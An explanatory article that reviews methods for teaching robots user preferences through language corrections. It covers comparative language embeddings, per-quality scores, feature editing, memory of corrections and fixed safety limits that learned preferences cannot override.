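If the robot describes its motion by five qualities, and each could go up or down in any of four places, there are 40 simple corrections. A sentence that singles out one of them carries up to 5.3 bits of information, while a choice between two clips carries at most one. Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback* that comparisons require so many questions partly because they leave out people's reasons.

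A robot can learn from what a user says only if it works out what the words mean. "Slower near the glass" doesn't specify how much slower, whether the rule covers only this glass or everything fragile, or whether it applies only today or permanently.

Pushing the arm away from the glass would be even harder to interpret. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) point out in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* that one physical correction changes many features of a motion at once. Their method also lets the user move an object while the robot's motion stays the same. If the owner slides the glass away from the arm's path, only the position of the glass can explain the edit.

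### Sentences as directions

One way to connect words to motion is to represent both as vectors. Yang, Jun and colleagues (2024), in *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback*, started with pairs of trajectories and sentences that describe how the second differs from the first. One network turns each trajectory into a vector φ, and a pretrained language model turns the sentence into a vector ψ. Training minimises:

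loss = −log σ( ψ · (φ_B − φ_A) )

The loss falls when the sentence's vector points in the same direction as the change from A to B. Suppose the vectors have two numbers, one for slowness and one for height. If "move slower" is (1, 0) and trajectory B differs from A by (0.8, 0), their dot product is 0.8 and the loss is 0.37. The learned vectors are longer, and their individual numbers don't have such clear meanings.

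At this stage, the sentences say nothing about what anyone likes. Preferences enter when a user watches a single trajectory and asks for a change. The method adds the sentence's vector to the trajectory's vector, which gives an imagined improved trajectory, φ + ψ. It then trains a reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula on two assumptions:

- The user prefers the improved trajectory to the original.
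- The user prefers this improvement to those that other sentences would have produced, because they could have asked for any of them.

If the owner says "slower", the robot also infers that speed matters more than height at the moment. That may be wrong if the owner mentioned the first problem they noticed.

Ten people tested the method on a real arm that had to pick up a spoon without passing over a pan on a stove. Each person answered 20 questions by typing a sentence about one trajectory and 20 by choosing between two trajectories. Survey scores were 23.9% higher on average for the language method than for comparisons, and each language question took 11.3% less time, even with the typing. Nine people found language time-efficient, while only one found comparisons so. But eight found comparisons convenient and only six found language convenient, so some people may prefer pressing a button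 to typing.

The robot's task in the study was fairly easy. The instructions told participants to avoid the pan, and the robot chose its motions from 32 recordings rather than producing new ones. On new pairs in two simulated environments, the sentence vector pointed the wrong way about one time in six. The method also can't handle feedback about objects missing from its training data. Hirota and colleagues later added a rule that uses information gain to choose which trajectory to show next. The rule raised survey scores by 8.31% over random choice.

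### Qualities that people name themselves

A vague comparison can also become clearer if people say which quality they are judging. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes two attempts to put toast on a plate. In one, the robot touches the toast with its gripper instead of using the spatula, which is unhygienic. In the other, it uses the spatula but drops the toast. People could disagree about which attempt is better overall, but they would probably agree about which is cleaner.

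In Freeform Preference Learning, annotators watch two complete trajectories, name whatever qualities they consider relevant and pick a winner for each. The reward model takes the name of a quality, l, as an extra input. For each answer, the loss is:

loss = −log σ( r(preferred, l) − r(rejected, l) )

Suppose the robot carries the mug slowly and sets it down gently in run A, but is fast and rough in run B. The model can learn to score A higher for "care" and B higher for "speed", whereas a single overall score would have to favour one of them. Because the model builds on a pretrained vision-language model, it can also treat "speed", "fast" and "efficient" as similar requests.

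The policy then learns by imitation from all the recorded runs, good and bad, but it also receives each run's scores as inputs. Training maximises:

Σ log π(a_t | s_t, l_1, r(τ, l_1), …, l_K, r(τ, l_K))

This resembles RECAP's "Advantage: positive" label, but with a number for each quality instead of a single label. When the robot is in use, the user or developer requests high scores. The team rescales the scores for each quality so that +1 means one standard deviation better than the average recording.

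Users can also request a combination of scores that appears in no recording. In a simulated test, the recordings showed a robot placing a nut quickly on a left peg and slowly on a right peg. When asked for the right peg and high speed, the policy placed nuts there faster than the robot did in any recording. Its throughput was 1.19, compared with 0.83 for the best alternative.

On four real-robot tasks, Freeform Preference Learning beat the next-best method by an average of 38 percentage points. The alternatives included training on success labels alone and training on overall preferences. Each method had 20 attempts per task, so an average lead this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. But one of the tasks tested whether a user could redirect the robot to a different bowl, which suits a method that keeps its scores separate. In a simulated task of sorting two objects, Freeform Preference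 Learning scored 84% and training on overall preferences scored 79%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The method requires a lot of work from annotators, who compared 295 pairs of trajectories for the toast task and gave 1,477 answers, using 41 different names for qualities. Each answer took less time than an ordinary comparison because annotators gave about five answers per viewing, but 295 pairs is too many to expect of a household. The robot also has to make new trial runs between rounds of training. After training, the policy accepts only a fixed set of qualities, so an owner who asks for "quieter" may get no response.

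### Editing the robot's features

Language can also supply a feature that the robot's reward lacks, such as distance from glass. FLEX, the system in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), uses a language model to change the list of features after each correction. It applies three operations in order:

1. Add a feature if the existing list can't account for the correction, such as distance from the wine glass. The language model writes the code that calculates it.
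2. Generalise features that are too narrow. Distance from the glass may become distance from anything fragile.
3. Mask features that no longer seem relevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

After the language correction identifies which features matter, the robot uses demonstrations to estimate how much weight to give each one.

Researchers from MIT and New York University scored the resulting behaviour from 0 for the worst possible to 1 for the best. Across seven simulated navigation problems, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00, while an earlier method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59. In longer tests with five consecutive corrections, FLEX usually learned the right reward after one or two corrections, while the alternatives got worse as they accumulated irrelevant features.

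Twelve people then corrected simulated robot arms in their own words. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method for performing the task, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences. But the researchers had shown them the target motion, so the participants were describing someone else's preference.

FLEX relies on the language model's common sense to decide how far to generalise, and the team acknowledges that this fails for personal or counterintuitive preferences. If the owner wants the robot to avoid one chipped bowl because it belonged to a grandparent, a rule about all fragile things would not match that preference. FLEX also ignores the words "even further" in "stay even further away from the laptop". With masking, a correction about the laptop could lead the language model to remove a feature for distance from the kettle. Developers should therefore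 keep features needed for safety off the list that FLEX can edit.

### How much, and for how long

A robot can learn what "a bit more firmly" means if its motions already lie on a scale. Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues (2026), in *TacStyle*, trained a network to give every recorded trajectory a number z, such that the difference between two numbers is proportional to the difference between the motions:

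|z_i − z_j| ≈ β · d(trajectory i, trajectory j)

A language model receives the two ends of the scale, each labelled, for example as "gentle" and "firm", and picks a value for the user's request. Its instructions are to move the value by 10–20% of the range for "slightly more" and 30–40% for "much more". If the scale runs from 0 to 1 and the robot is wiping at 0.4, "slightly firmer" gives 0.5 to 0.6 and "much firmer" gives 0.7 to 0.8.

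The team tested TacStyle on simulated table wiping and on a real arm that folded a T-shirt with a person. It matched the requested styles most closely on both tasks, although policies trained directly on language did about as well when every recorded style had a label. TacStyle needed labels only for the extremes. When the researchers repeatedly asked for a slightly looser fold, TacStyle kept loosening it, while the language-trained policies soon stopped changing the tightness. However, a language model wrote all the requests, and the scale covered only one quality at a time, so TacStyle can't follow a request like "firmly but slowly".

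The scale also limits how hard a user can make the robot wipe, since even "as hard as you can" should produce no more than the firmest recorded wipe. TacStyle instructs the language model to stay within this range, but the model may not always do so. An ordinary program should therefore enforce the range as well. Even with the range enforced, the firmest wipe that suits a table might break a wine glass.

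When a robot forgets corrections, its users have to repeat them. *Learning to Learn Faster from Human Feedback with Language Model Predictive Control* (Liang, Xia and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, addresses this problem. Users taught robots by typing messages. The language model PaLM 2 turned each message into reward code, which a controller turned into motion. The model adapted within a conversation but lost any instruction that no longer fitted in its input.

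The team trained PaLM 2 to predict how a teaching session would continue, using complete sessions that included the users' messages, the robot's code and whether the session succeeded. When a new user typed a message, the model generated several possible continuations, and the system used the next piece of code from one predicted to succeed with few corrections. On tasks outside the training data, this raised the success rate by 26.9% and cut the average number of corrections from 2.4 to 1.9. At a median of 56 seconds per exchange, avoiding half a correction saves about 28 seconds. Users mostly taught the robots to do tasks, so the results are weaker evidence about learning one person's tastes.

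*CarryOn* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a more recent system, stores preferences in a separate memory. Its planner writes lasting preferences into a user's profile and keeps temporary requests in the current conversation. If a vegetarian user asks for food, the robot can plan to look for a carrot under a cover, and it changes its plan if it finds meat there. When the user changes their mind, one sentence is enough to replace the old entry, whereas in the earlier example it took ten new answers just to cancel out ten old ones. However, the planner can also erase a preference by mistake after a single remark, if it takes "quickly, I'm late" as a lasting wish.

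### When comparing clips is exhausting

For some people, language may be the only practical way to teach a robot. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) studied ten adults with partial or complete paralysis, who watched videos of a robot preparing a meal and expressed their preferences in three ways. A questionnaire took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average, and free comments took 6 minutes 16 seconds. The comparison method needed 153 answers, but participants had given only about 41 when the researchers stopped them after 30 minutes. At that rate, all 153 would take almost two hours.

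This version of the comparison method was demanding because it asked about every pair instead of only the most informative ones. The questionnaire was also faster than free comments, although participants found the comments less mentally and physically demanding. The argument for language is that people can comment on anything, whereas each new task needs a new questionnaire. People can also describe combinations, as in Shankar and colleagues' example of a user who likes fast robots and silent robots but is startled by one that is both.

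Their system uses a language model and a framework from occupational therapy to identify the need behind each comment. It then writes decision trees that set the robot's speed, its distance from the user and how often it announces what it is doing. For example, the distance might be medium by default and high when the robot approaches someone's weaker side. A second language model checks that the trees have no missing branches, but not whether their settings are sensible. Three occupational therapists reviewed the results and judged them safe and faithful to what the participants had asked for.

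The study left out feeding and handing over objects, so the robot never touched anyone. Errors matter most in those tasks, because a person who can't move their arms can't push a spoon away. All the participants could speak or type, and the researchers warn that speech recognition may fail for people with more severe speech difficulties. Those users may also be the least able to correct the robot if it mistakes "slower" for "closer".

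### Dangerous requests and misheard words

A robot can receive a clear request for something dangerous. Its owner might call "faster" from the next room while the robot is carrying a full kettle past a child. The robot may understand the word correctly, but the owner may not know where the child is. Or the owner might say "don't go faster" and the microphone might miss the first word.

Asking a question helps when the user's words are unclear. In *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026), the robot suggests tasks and the user chooses. The robot scores each task by multiplying its relevance to the situation by the chance that this user would want help with it. If fetching a cup scores 0.9 for relevance and 0.4 for preference, and carrying the laundry scores 0.6 and 0.8, the results are 0.36 and 0.48, so the robot suggests the laundry first. A wrong guess takes up only a moment of the user's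 time, because the robot doesn't move until the user chooses. But a question offers little protection against a request that the user really means, since the owner who called "faster" would probably confirm it.

Another approach lets users add restrictions in words but never remove the basic ones. In *From Words to Safety* (2025), users can give a moving robot rules such as "move slowly near the crib". A language model turns each rule into settings for a safety filter, which enforces it in addition to the ordinary limits on collisions. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (2024) similarly uses camera images and a person's words to add restrictions while the robot is running.

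With this design, a misheard sentence usually makes the robot too cautious instead of too bold. The exception is when the robot applies a rule to the wrong object. If it slows down near a chair instead of the crib, the collision limits still apply, but the parent may stop watching because they think the crib has extra protection.

### Preferences within fixed limits

The broader principle is that a learned preference should choose only among behaviours that fixed limits permit. If w stands for the user's learned weights and Φ(τ) for the features of a trajectory, the robot would:

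maximise w · Φ(τ) over trajectories τ in S

S is the set of permitted trajectories, and nothing the user says can enlarge it. If safety were instead one more quality with its own weight, repeated requests to hurry could override it. Suppose a short route past the child gains 3 points for speed and loses 10 for danger, while a longer route scores 0. With a weight of 1 on speed, the short route totals −7 and the robot takes the longer one. If the requests raise that weight to 4, the short route totals +2 and the robot takes it. A fixed limit on distance from the child rules out the short route whatever the weights are.

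Like constrained learning, this separates what people want from how much harm is tolerable. It also protects people who never agreed to the owner's preferences, such as the child, and makes testing more manageable. By the 3/n rule, showing an accident rate below one in 500 for each of the 1,024 tastes in the earlier mug example would take about 1.5 million trials without an accident. A developer who trusts the limits can focus on testing them with the most extreme tastes they allow.

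Like MO-VLA's adjustable policy, Freeform Preference Learning needs a separate safety limit, because a user could otherwise ask for high speed and a low safety score.

The main objection to fixed limits is that they can block things people have good reason to want. A rule that keeps the gripper 50 centimetres from every person would stop a robot from feeding someone with paralysis, who may need the robot most. Robledo and colleagues note that in physical rehabilitation, some people want gentle help and others want firmer support. A force limit low enough for every patient could make the robot useless to some of them. Adults also take small risks with their own bodies every day, and a manufacturer that forbids all such risks makes a choice that arguably belongs to the user.

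This objection is convincing for risks that fall on the user alone, but much weaker for risks to other people. It also doesn't justify letting a spoken request change a limit. A therapist could assess a patient, set a maximum force for that patient and record the reason, and the patient could then ask for any force below that limit. The limit would stay fixed during use but differ between people and tasks. The patient would still depend on someone else's approval, and a patient who has to wait weeks for an appointment would have good reason to complain.

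Safety limits that vary with the task can also fail when the system misreads an instruction. CarryOn has a shield that predicts where the gripper and anything it carries will go, and blocks actions that would bring them too close to an obstacle. In 900 test runs, a policy already trained for safety broke the rules 52.6% of the time, and the shield cut this to 6.1%. But a robot can't pick up a mug without touching it, so the shield has to make exceptions for the object the robot should grasp and the place where the object should go. A vision-language model identifies both from the instruction. If the owner says "put the mug by the glass" and the model treats the glass as the destination, the shield will allow the robot to hit the glass.
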